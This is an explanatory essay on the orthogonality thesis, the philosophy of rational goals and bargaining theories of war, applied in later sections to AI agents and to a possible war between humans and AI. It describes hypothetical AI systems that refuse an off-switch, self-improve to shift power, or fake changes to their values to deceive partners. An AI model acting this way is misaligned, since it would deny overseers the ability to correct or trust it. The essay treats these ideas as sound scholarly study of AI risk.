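Followers of Immanuel Kant reject Hume's starting point and hold that moral principles are principles of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a modern version of this view, on which agents commit themselves to these principles by willing anything at all. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that Hume's followers can't accept only the rule that people should take the means to their ends, because that rule has no force without other principles about which ends to adopt. If the rule had force on its own, a man could give himself a reason to buy a thousand spoons simply by deciding to own them.

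Armstrong mentions a related argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argues that every agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue its goals, whatever they are, so it must claim a right to them, and consistency requires it to grant every other agent the same right. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful, because an agent whose goal is to make paperclips can want freedom for itself and none for anyone else without contradicting itself.

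Even if the Kantians are right about what agents ought to do, agents don't always do it. The encyclopedia's example is someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should be working. A Kantian could call a brilliant but ruthless planner irrational and still agree that one might exist. Bostrom stated the thesis in terms of intelligence instead of rationality for roughly this reason.

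Moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral truths, have an argument that does make a prediction. Dung attributes it to the mathematician Olle Häggström:

1. There are objective moral truths, and it is possible to know them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (a view called internalism).
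4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would be motivated to act morally.

Both views are common among philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism, while 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured the opposite view. The figures don't show how many hold both views, and Dung expects realists to be less likely than others to be internalists.

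Dung replies that internalism is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists accept that there could be a professor who writes excellent papers about duty but feels no motivation to do her own duty. They say that she doesn't really judge that she ought to do anything, and only uses the word "ought" as others use it. Similarly, a machine might answer every question about ethics correctly and then turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist would conclude that its answers had been insincere, but the machine would be just as dangerous. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational.

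If the professor doesn't truly grasp moral claims, as this reply suggests, then a very intelligent agent may fail to understand something, and a realist could call that a lack of intelligence. Bostrom answers that an agent might reason perfectly about means and ends but lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. The realist may refuse to call this agent intelligent, but would still have no reason to expect skilled planners to be morally good.

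### Pain on Tuesdays and preferences in circles

Some goals look irrational even though they involve no moral failing. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, even though the man has made no mistake about the facts.

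Sharon Street has defended the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and Richard Chappell discusses her defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street observes that if the man's preferences change at midnight, he is effectively at war with himself. On Monday he schedules an operation without anaesthetic, and on Tuesday he tries to escape it. His intelligence is the same on both days, and only his values differ. She then considers a man who stays indifferent on Tuesdays themselves. His indifference no longer seems irrational, because he might watch his pain calmly, as a Buddhist monk might, and hardly suffer.

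Chappell objects that this man's pains may feel less bad on Tuesdays than on other days, in which case his preference makes sense for an ordinary reason. To test for true indifference, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, produced by a machine that makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such, but if he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

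Chappell's argument makes it harder to accept Hume's view that only a mistaken belief can make a preference unreasonable. It does not weaken the orthogonality thesis, because the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays could still be very good at planning. He could find the best surgeon and the cheapest clinic, and schedule the operation for a Tuesday because he doesn't care about pain he will feel that day.

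A less controversial way to criticise preferences is to show that they are inconsistent. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10 cents to swap a drink for one she prefers. If she starts with cocoa, she will pay to swap it for coffee, then the coffee for tea, then the tea for cocoa. She now has the drink she started with and is 30 cents poorer, and a trader could repeat this until her money ran out. Philosophers call this a money pump. It is an argument for transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

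The argument isn't conclusive, since she might see what the trader is doing and refuse to swap, but decision theorists usually treat transitivity as a condition of rationality. If she accepts it, becoming more rational will change what she wants. However, she can break the circle by reversing any one of her three preferences. Each reversal puts a different drink at the top of her ranking, and all three rankings are equally consistent. A person who ranks paperclips above money, money above human lives, and paperclips above human lives already satisfies transitivity.

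### Criticising one's own goals

Stanovich thinks that rationality should include evaluating one's goals as well as pursuing them efficiently. He uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want not to want it. A rational person would notice this conflict and try to resolve it.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar point against Bostrom. They accept that purely instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, can be combined with any goal. But they argue that human intelligence is more general, since people also think about their goals, sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, and act on the result. Someone raised to care only about counting sand, for example, could come to see that there were better things to do. Müller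 and Cannon see no reason why an agent with more of this general intelligence would be unable or unwilling to do the same.

Dung replies that an agent can be able to revise a goal without having a motive to. An agent that wants only paperclips will judge a new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, so it will nearly always keep the old one. Dung has more trouble explaining why people do change their goals. The more plausible suggestion is that intelligence and final goals may be independent in machines but not in people. The other is that our real final goals are biological drives such as eating, which nobody revises, but hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause.

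Unlike the paperclip maker, people have many goals, which are often vague and conflict with one another, so a follower of Hume can allow for a good deal of self-criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who limits their desire for leisure because professional success matters more to them. It adds that a person may discount a desire that rests on a factual mistake or would not survive calm deliberation. The smoker's second-order desire works the same way, since it is also something the smoker already wants.

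Better reasoning can change what people want. It could end a conflict if the parties' demands rested on confusion, or if they had overlooked something they cared about more. But how their wants change will depend on the rest of their values, so two people who start with very different values might both reflect carefully and still disagree.

### Changing goals to get a better deal

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes another way intelligence might change values. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and an agent's utility function is the full set of its utilities.) An agent usually has good reason to keep its goals, because a paperclip maker that switched to making thumbtacks would make fewer paperclips. But other agents may treat it better if its goals change.

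Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent will want to change its utility function when it expects the change to serve its current one better. This usually requires that the agent cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe the change. For example, suppose an agent promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, it gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean, which leaves the agent worse off than if she had been nice and it had kept its promise. If the agent could visibly make itself hate breaking promises, Alice would trust it.

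The same method works in bargaining. Two agents must agree on how to split $100, or both get nothing. If one of them visibly changes its values so that it would rather get nothing than less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. But if both do this, no split is acceptable to both, so they get nothing.

It is possible to work out when the change is worth the risk, on the assumption that two unchanged agents would split the money evenly. Let p be the chance that the other agent has already made the same change. In dollars, which are all that the agent originally wanted, its expected gains are:

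- with the change: 80(1 − p)
- without it: 50(1 − p) + 20p

The change pays if p is below 0.6. If each agent independently puts p at 0.5, both will change and both will end up with nothing, despite having calculated correctly. (How commitments like this can lead to fighting is a matter for the next section.)

Agents might also use this power to make peace. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance by each valuing both products equally. They would then share the same values and could disagree only about facts. But an agent would prefer to fake such a change, so its partners would demand proof that is hard to forge.

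A more intelligent agent will probably understand these strategies better, so its values will come to depend on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible with any environment, and the weak version is that almost any pairing is compatible with some environment. Their argument counts only against the strong version. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else has no reason to change its goals, but where many equals compete to survive, an agent might have to replace nearly all its original goals with whatever values make others treat it well.

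Bostrom had already listed this kind of case as an exception, and his thesis still holds because it is about what is possible in principle. The agent also adopts its new values because they serve its old ones, not because of any moral insight. Miller and colleagues add that fierce competition might push all the agents towards the same utility function without making them cooperate. Agents that each care mainly about their own survival have the same kind of goal but are still rivals.

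### Ability and values in people

Both sides of the debate cite intelligent people as examples. In an online summary of his paper, Dung repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong lists scientists of very different moral character, from the humanitarian Darwin through the vindictive Newton to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. These examples are not random samples, and either side could easily find more.

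Surveys provide better evidence, at least about political attitudes. Jedinger and Burger (2021), in *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?*, combined 20 independent samples totaling 46,426 people. They counted opposition to government intervention in markets and acceptance of economic inequality as economically conservative attitudes. The average correlation with cognitive ability was .07, so people with higher ability tended to be very slightly more economically conservative. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 52% of people with above-average ability would be more economically conservative than average.

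The correlation varied widely between studies. Jedinger and Burger estimate that 95% of similar future studies would find correlations between −.16 and .29. The correlation was .13 in samples representative of a population and about zero among students and online volunteers. It was .11 when researchers asked about particular policies, but ability had no clear relationship with whether people described themselves as economically liberal or conservative.

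Social attitudes show a stronger link in the opposite direction. Jedinger and Burger cite an earlier meta-analysis of 67 studies, in which the average correlation between ability and conservative attitudes was −.20. The correlation was negative in 57 of the studies and positive in nine. Most of this research is about issues such as immigration, women's rights and traditional norms. With a correlation of −.20, about 56% of people with above-average ability would be less socially conservative than average. Greater ability therefore doesn't go with a consistent move to the left or the right.

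It is also unclear how far these correlations reflect values. In a survey of 3,375 Americans, Jedinger and Burger found that people who did better on a short vocabulary test tended to have higher incomes, which went with more conservative economic views, but also less need for certainty, which went with less conservative ones. A rich voter and a poor voter might care equally about their own incomes but disagree about taxes because of what each stands to lose. Others may oppose a minimum wage because of a factual belief that it would reduce employment.

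Generosity, too, is an imperfect measure of how much people care about others. Abler people could give more without caring more, because they earn more on average and a gift of $100 is a smaller sacrifice for them. Some people also give to improve their reputation.

None of these correlations can prove or refute the orthogonality thesis. A correlation of zero in people would not show that a far more intelligent agent could have any goal, because humans are only a small part of the range of possible minds. Bostrom remarks that even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains. A strong correlation would not refute the thesis either, because the thesis requires only that exceptions be possible. Shared upbringing, schooling or evolutionary history could produce a strong correlation among people that did not extend to other kinds of agent.

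The correlations are more useful for predicting whether equally able people will agree. If two traits have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of one among people with the same score on the other is √(1 − r²) times its value in the whole population. For ability and social attitudes, this factor is √(1 − 0.20²), or about 0.98. Even if the true correlation were 0.30 and measurement error had made it look smaller, the factor would be 0.95. On these figures, people with exactly the same ability, however high, would disagree about social questions almost as much as people in general do.

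## Why intelligent and rational agents can still fight

People of equal ability often want different things, but that alone does not explain why they fight. Fighting uses up money, time and lives. Two sides that could foresee roughly how a fight would end could agree on that result in advance and share what the fight would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this as the central puzzle about war. He accepted that some leaders are irrational, and that others start wars because the losses will fall on soldiers and citizens. He asked whether two rational leaders who took the losses fully into account could still end up fighting.

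### The settlement range

Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a piece of land worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. State A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. The expected value of fighting is then:

- for A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- for B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

State A does better by settling if it gets more than 50. State B does better by settling if it gets more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Both states therefore prefer settling to fighting if A gets between 50 and 70. This is the settlement range, the set of divisions that every party prefers to fighting.

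The range is 20 wide because the two sides' costs of fighting add up to 20. A change in the balance of power moves the range without narrowing it. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100, so B would have to accept a worse deal but would still have no reason to fight.

Fearon used this reasoning against several popular explanations of war. One is that a state goes to war when it expects to gain more than it loses. If A now holds only 30 of the land and expects to end up with the equivalent of 50 by fighting, it expects to gain from war. But it would gain more from a treaty that gave it 60, and B would also prefer that treaty to war. Another explanation is that no world government can stop states from fighting. That explains why they are able to fight, but not why they would choose such a wasteful way to divide the land.

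The result rests on three assumptions. First, both sides know that there is one true probability that A would win, even if they are unsure what it is. Second, the prize can be split in any proportion. Third, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each likes a certain 50 at least as much as an even chance of 100 or nothing. Fearon doubted that many leaders had liked gambling in this sense, with Hitler as a possible exception.

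### Private information

So far each side has known the other's costs. Now suppose that only B knows its cost of fighting, which is equally likely to be 10 or 40, and that State A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If the cost is 40, B expects 0.4 × 100 − 40 = 0 from fighting, so it would rather accept a share of 1 than fight.

- If A demands 70, B accepts whatever its cost is, and A gets 70. (With a cost of 10, B is exactly indifferent, so assume that it accepts.)
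- If A demands 99, B accepts if its cost is 40 and fights if its cost is 10. On average A gets 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 50 = 74.5.

The larger demand is worth more to A, so A rationally runs a 50% risk of a fight. If they fight, A can expect 50 and B can expect 30, although both would have preferred a split of 60 for A and 40 for B. A has still not miscalculated, because the larger demand is its best choice whenever the chance that B has the higher cost is above 20/49, or about 41%.

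A's demand works only if B believes that it is final, which is why it matters that A gets only one. If B refused 99, A would learn that B's cost was 10 and would want to offer better terms. But if B expected better terms to follow, it might refuse the first demand even if its cost was 40.

A cannot learn B's cost by asking. If B's cost is 40, it gets 1 by telling the truth and 30 by persuading A that its cost is 10, so B would claim a cost of 10 whether its cost was 10 or 40. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, announcements that don't directly affect either side's payoff leave both the demand and the risk of war unchanged, provided that A does not choose its demands at random.

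German leaders met this difficulty in July 1914, when they were backing Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because the Germans knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Three days earlier their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, Britain may not have seen until 29 July that it needed to give a stronger warning.

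A will believe B only if B does something it would not do if its cost of war were 40. B might mobilise troops, sign an alliance, or make a public pledge that its leaders would be punished for breaking. The most convincing actions often work because they create a real risk of war, which a state that dreads war would not take. Fearon therefore warns that costly signals do not remove the danger of war by miscalculation and may increase it.

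States hide their strength as well as their costs. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.5. With costs of 10 each, A will accept no less than 70 and B no less than 40, which together exceed the land's value of 100. Russia and Japan disagreed in a similar way before their war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan knew more, because it had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and understood how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

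Hidden information is less convincing as an explanation of long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and determination. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell also points out that the standard models have an odd implication: a state that knows its opponent's minimum terms always prefers to meet them, as A would always settle for 70 if it knew that B's cost was 10. But Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he could see no way of accommodating him.

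This evidence does not rule out hidden information as a cause. Powell calls the move to other explanations a research "bet" in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. He suggests that hidden information may start many wars, and that opponents who can be satisfied settle early, so the long wars are fought against those who cannot be.

### Commitment problems

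Fighting can also break out when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a prize of 100 is at stake in each of two years. State A would win a war with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.2 next year, because State B is growing stronger. Fighting costs each side 10, and whoever wins a war this year takes both years' prizes. If A fights now, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150.

To keep the peace, B can give A at most this year's whole prize of 100. Next year B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it will not settle for less, and A will get at most 30. Peace is worth at most 100 + 30 = 130 to A, so A attacks.

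B expects only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 from that war. Both would do better if A took 100 this year and 60 next year, which would give A 160 and B 40. But next year B will be strong enough to get at least 70, and nothing will oblige it to settle for 40. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to rely on B's promise to accept 40, even if B is sincere.

Powell's general condition for this kind of war is that the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what there is to divide, minus what the two sides could get by fighting now. Here it is 200 − 150 − 30 = 20. The shift is the increase in what B can get by fighting, from 30 now to 70 next year, which is 40. Since 40 is more than 20, no peaceful deal will hold. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B could get 40 by fighting next year, so the shift would be 10 and the two sides could make a deal.

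The same condition applies inside countries. Powell describes a model of coups in which the rich can overthrow a government of the poor only during an economic crisis. The government would like to promise them low taxes, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once the crisis had passed, so the rich stage a coup while they can.

In the two-year example, A fights because it plans ahead. If it considered only this year, it would expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting and would accept an offer of 80. Next year it would be weaker and might settle for 20. A would then end up with 100 instead of the 150 it expects from fighting, but the two sides together would have 200 instead of 180.

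Fearon observes that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear a later attack. Its rival's future strength is enough to cause this fear, even if the state does not suspect its rival of bad motives. The rising state may even gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, which is how Fearon interprets the practice of "compensation" in older great-power diplomacy.

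A large advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. In the one-year example, suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. Then A expects 65 from a surprise attack, and B expects 45 from its own. A deal would have to give them at least 110 in total to keep both from attacking, but there is only 100 to divide.

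Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out every peaceful division. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A smaller advantage only narrows the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. If A's chance of winning is 0.65 when it attacks first and 0.55 when B does, the shares for A that keep both from attacking run from 55 to 65 instead of from 50 to 70. That leaves less room for error if the sides are also hiding something.

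Sometimes the prize is itself a source of strength, such as high ground on a border. A state that gives up part of it will be weaker in the next round of bargaining and may have to give up more. Powell reports Fearon's surprising result that this need not cause war if small concessions shift power only slightly. The stronger side can keep taking slices that are each too small to be worth a war. A sudden jump in power, such as might follow the loss of a mountain pass, is more dangerous. Powell calculates that if fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. If fighting destroys a fifth, losing the pass would have to reduce a state's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points, which Powell thinks is less plausible.

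### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, because only one prince can sit on a throne and each side may want the whole of a holy site. Fearon counted indivisible prizes as a third possible cause of war between rational states, but thought it a weak one, because one side can pay the other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France, or the two can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When states reject such arrangements, it is usually because of domestic politics. Before the Franco-Prussian war of 1870, for example, nobody seems to have proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne alternate, because the public would not have accepted it.

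Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If the disputed land cannot be split, A and B can hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of getting it. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from fighting. But whoever loses the lottery gets nothing, and could still expect 50 (if A) or 30 (if B) from a war, so the loser would fight unless something bound it to accept the result. Similarly, people in a contract dispute can save money by going to arbitration instead of court, but only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

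The same argument applies to a leader who enjoys risk. A lottery with the same odds as the war offers the same gamble without the costs, so a leader who prefers war to any fixed division should still prefer the lottery to war.

### Incompatible commitments

Binding promises would solve the two-year problem and make the lottery work, but they can also cause fights. Miller and colleagues' agents, who could visibly change their values to get a better deal, can both end up refusing less than $80 of the same $100. One might hope that they would avoid this if each could see and respond to the other's commitment.

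*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that this is not always enough. Two people want to meet at one of three possible times. The first time is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second time is worth 1 and 3, and the third time is worth 1 to each. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Each leaves the negotiation to an AI assistant, a program that can read the other assistant's code before it chooses.

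One program is stubborn and always picks its owner's favourite time. Another is flexible. It also picks its owner's favourite, except that it gives way if the other program is the stubborn one. Let q be the first person's probability that the second will use the flexible program and otherwise the stubborn one. For the first person:

- using the stubborn program is worth 3q
- always accepting the other person's favourite time is worth 1

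The stubborn program is better if q is above one third. If each person thinks there is an even chance that the other is flexible, both will use the stubborn program and they will never meet. The programs can read each other perfectly, but each person had to choose one without knowing what the other would choose. Each made the best choice given their beliefs, which may have been reasonable on the evidence.

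DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which people use programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains a default and works out what would happen if both defaults ran. If the defaults would clash and both programs specify the same improvement, the programs switch to it. Here they could switch to the third time, which gives each side 1 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that people have no reason to refuse such a program for fear of losing bargaining power if they are certain that others will not punish a willingness to renegotiate, and if they choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff.

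Under similar assumptions, each person can count on at least their lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes, meaning those that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. In this example, that payoff is 1. A coin toss between the two favourite times would be worth 2 to each person, but the proof does not guarantee that they will agree to one. The proof also assumes that the programs can read each other's code exactly. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that making agents reveal their source code may be impractical.

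Parties who can sign binding agreements may still fail to agree on one. If they disagree about what would happen without a deal, they will also disagree about which deals are improvements. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies a way around this problem. The parties bind themselves to act on the result of a substitute game. It has the same strategic structure as the original, but each outcome is better for all of them than the corresponding outcome in the original. They should expect the substitute to play out as the original would have, so they can all accept it without agreeing on how that would be.

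### Is the list of causes complete?

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) sort these causes into a taxonomy, which has six entries in its full version. They call an agent rational if it maximises expected utility given its own beliefs. They believe the taxonomy covers every way such agents can end up in costly conflict, apart from a few implausible cases.

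| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private information | A side cannot or will not prove its strength or its willingness to fight | State A demands 99 without knowing B's cost |
| Inability to commit | A side would gain by breaking the deal | B promises to take only 40 next year |
| Indivisible prize and no lottery | The parties cannot split the prize or draw lots for it | Two states fight over a holy site |
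| Bad equilibrium | Each side rightly expects the other to choose the worse option | Two hunters each catch a hare when together they could have caught a stag |
| Miscoordination | Each side aims at a good outcome but misjudges the other | Two people both use stubborn programs |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | A side expects to suffer for offering to cooperate | An agent always defects, in case its opponent punishes cooperators |

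The argument for completeness starts from a theorem by Kalai and colleagues about conditional commitments, commitments that depend on what the other side commits to. If agents have full information, can make conditional commitments and can use a shared lottery, then any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself is an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is inefficient, the agents must lack full information, the ability to make conditional commitments, or a shared lottery. If an efficient equilibrium exists, they may still settle into an inefficient one, or they may reach no equilibrium because they misjudge each other. In that last case, each side is either trying for an efficient outcome or not.

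Much of this classification is a series of yes-or-no questions, so few cases fall outside it. As a result, some categories are very broad. Powell warns that "commitment problem" will become a catch-all label if the mechanism differs in every war. One of his own examples is the cost of staying armed. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that if the United States had to pay indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union, the expense might drive it to war or dictatorship. Neither country would have faced that choice if both could have bound themselves to disarm, so the case belongs under inability to commit. But the war would come from the expense of deterrence rather than from a shift in power like the one in the two-year example.

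Clifton says in a footnote that conflict between rational agents over something indivisible is not inefficient for them, but the appendix lists indivisibility as a cause of inefficient conflict. The appendix is right by the essay's own definition of inefficient conflict. If A wins the holy site in a war, both sides would have preferred A to get it without fighting, since each would have saved 10.

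Another difficulty is that the taxonomy works only after someone has listed everyone whose choices matter. Powell describes a faction that goes to war because victory would help it stay in power, even though its country as a whole would do better to settle. The war looks irrational if only the countries count as parties, but it is a commitment problem if the factions count too, because the rival faction cannot promise to share power fairly after a settlement.

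A more serious gap is that none of the six entries clearly covers agents who openly disagree. Suppose A and B have seen all the same evidence about a possible war, but A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts A's chance at 0.5. With costs of 10 each, A wants at least 80 and B will give up at most 60. They fight even though they have no facts to disclose, the land is divisible, both would keep any deal they made, and each knows exactly what the other will do.

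Fearon rules this case out by requiring that rational agents with the same information reach the same beliefs. Clifton and colleagues require only that agents act on the beliefs they have. A defender of their taxonomy could reply that A and B each expect to do well in the war, so both would prefer an accurate simulation to fighting it, but they have no way to run one and bind themselves to the result. That may be true, but this reply stretches the meaning of "inability to commit" even further.

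### What greater ability would change

Greater intelligence helps most directly when two sides disagree because a war is too complicated for them to predict. Fearon gives the example of military analysts who have the same facts about technology and tactics but draw different conclusions. He attributes this to bounded rationality, the limits of what people can work out. Better analysts might agree more closely about who would win, and the two sides would then see a range of settlements they had missed.

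Intelligence helps less when the missing facts are secret. In the private-information example, a smarter A would still demand 99, because that was already its best choice. A might learn to guess B's cost from B's budget or troop movements, but a smarter B might also get better at hiding them.

B could prevent the fight if it had a way to prove its cost. If the cost is 10, B proves it and A demands 70. If B stays silent, A infers that the cost is 40, demands 99 and gets it. With many possible costs, the states most willing to fight reveal themselves first. The next most willing then gain nothing by staying silent, so they reveal themselves too, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. In this example, A keeps everything that peace saves, and its expected gain rises from 74.5 to 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 99 = 84.5. B gets the same as before, so A should ask for slightly less than 70 to give B a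 reason to provide the proof.

Unravelling can fail if the proof would reveal too much. A state might be unable to show how strong it is without exposing a secret weapon that its rival could copy or disable. Clifton suggests that AI systems could get round this by exchanging copies of themselves, which would inspect each other and report only what the two sides needed to make a deal. AI systems might also make more credible promises, for example by jointly building a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. In the two-year example, a binding promise by B to leave A 60 next year would prevent the war.

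These abilities are different from intelligence. Even a brilliant diplomat cannot let others inspect her mind, but anyone can read a simple program's code. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both fishing crews in the earlier social dilemma let this program decide for them, they would both hold back, and neither could gain by switching to another program. The program has almost no intelligence, but it solves a problem that clever crews could not solve by reasoning.

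Disclosure and commitment have limits even for very capable agents. An agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. Clifton also expects a dangerous period early in the development of advanced AI, when systems may be able to start destructive conflicts but not yet able to inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. An agent that paused to make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals.

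Incompatible commitments would remain a problem even if agents could disclose information and make commitments perfectly, because they will sometimes have to commit before they know what others will do. Being better able to commit could also make conflict worse, since two agents that have bound themselves to excessive demands may have to carry out their threats instead of backing down. According to Clifton, a partial improvement in credibility might encourage agents to carry out threats more often and increase the total losses from conflict. This claim rests on unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, so it is better treated as a possibility than as a finding.

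### War between humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to an unprecedented case, in which AI systems have roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours, and the ability to reason strategically. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain.

Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. Test scores do not show either side's chances of victory, there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and people may refuse to believe that a machine could be an opponent. The two sides may also analyse the same data in different ways. Such open disagreement would be hard to classify under the taxonomy, and sharing information would not necessarily end it.

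Growth in AI capabilities would also create a commitment problem. Humans would be like state A in the two-year example, stronger now but expecting to be weaker later. The most natural subjects for a treaty would make this worse, because agreements on them would themselves shift power. Even a little self-improvement would make AI systems stronger, and accepting an off-switch would make them weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement. Fearon's result about small slices gives some reason for hope if growth is gradual, but Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability are likely.

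Once a war had started, the two sides might find it hard to limit. Human enemies have often relied on focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. If q is the chance that the other side will hold back, then:

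- limited war is worth 0.4q
- total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.2q

Holding back is better only if q is above one half. A familiar boundary can make both sides that confident, but AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory for it to protect.

Goldstein does not estimate how likely such a war is, and the argument shows only that several known causes of war could be present at once. Goldstein proposes separate remedies for these causes, including measuring AI capabilities more carefully, capping their growth, designing systems that analyse information as people do, giving AI systems territory, and letting them take part in democratic politics. None of these requires either side to become more intelligent, and the cap would limit one side's abilities.

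## How biased judgement causes conflict, and whether intelligence prevents it

Two states that have seen the same evidence may still disagree about which of them would win a war, and fight because of it. Fearon excluded such cases by assuming that rational agents with the same information hold the same beliefs. Aumann (1976) went further in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proving that two people who start with the same beliefs and reason perfectly cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, even when each has evidence the other has not seen. When people do go on disagreeing, either they started from different beliefs or something has gone wrong in how they reason or share what they know.

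### Why rational people should come to agree

Suppose Ann and Ben know that a weighted coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and they think the two equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Ann gets heads and Ben gets tails. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, Ann's probability that the coin favours heads is now

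(1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3

and Ben's is 1/3. They tell each other these numbers. Ann realises that Ben would say 1/3 only if he had seen tails, and Ben realises that Ann must have seen heads. One head and one tail favour neither possibility, so both move to 1/2.

Ann and Ben each treat the other's opinion as a summary of evidence they have not seen, a point the economists Cowen and Hanson make in a passage quoted on Econlib (2015). They do not simply average their opinions. If both had seen heads, both would have announced 2/3 and then moved up to 4/5, because two heads are stronger evidence than one.

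The theorem requires the two people to have the same prior, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. Their current probabilities must also be common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

The proof starts with the set of all possibilities that common knowledge leaves open. Ann's private information narrows this set to one part. Since her probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same in every part she might be in, so it is also the probability over the whole set. The same reasoning applies to Ben, whose information divides the set differently. The event has only one probability over the set, so their probabilities must be equal.

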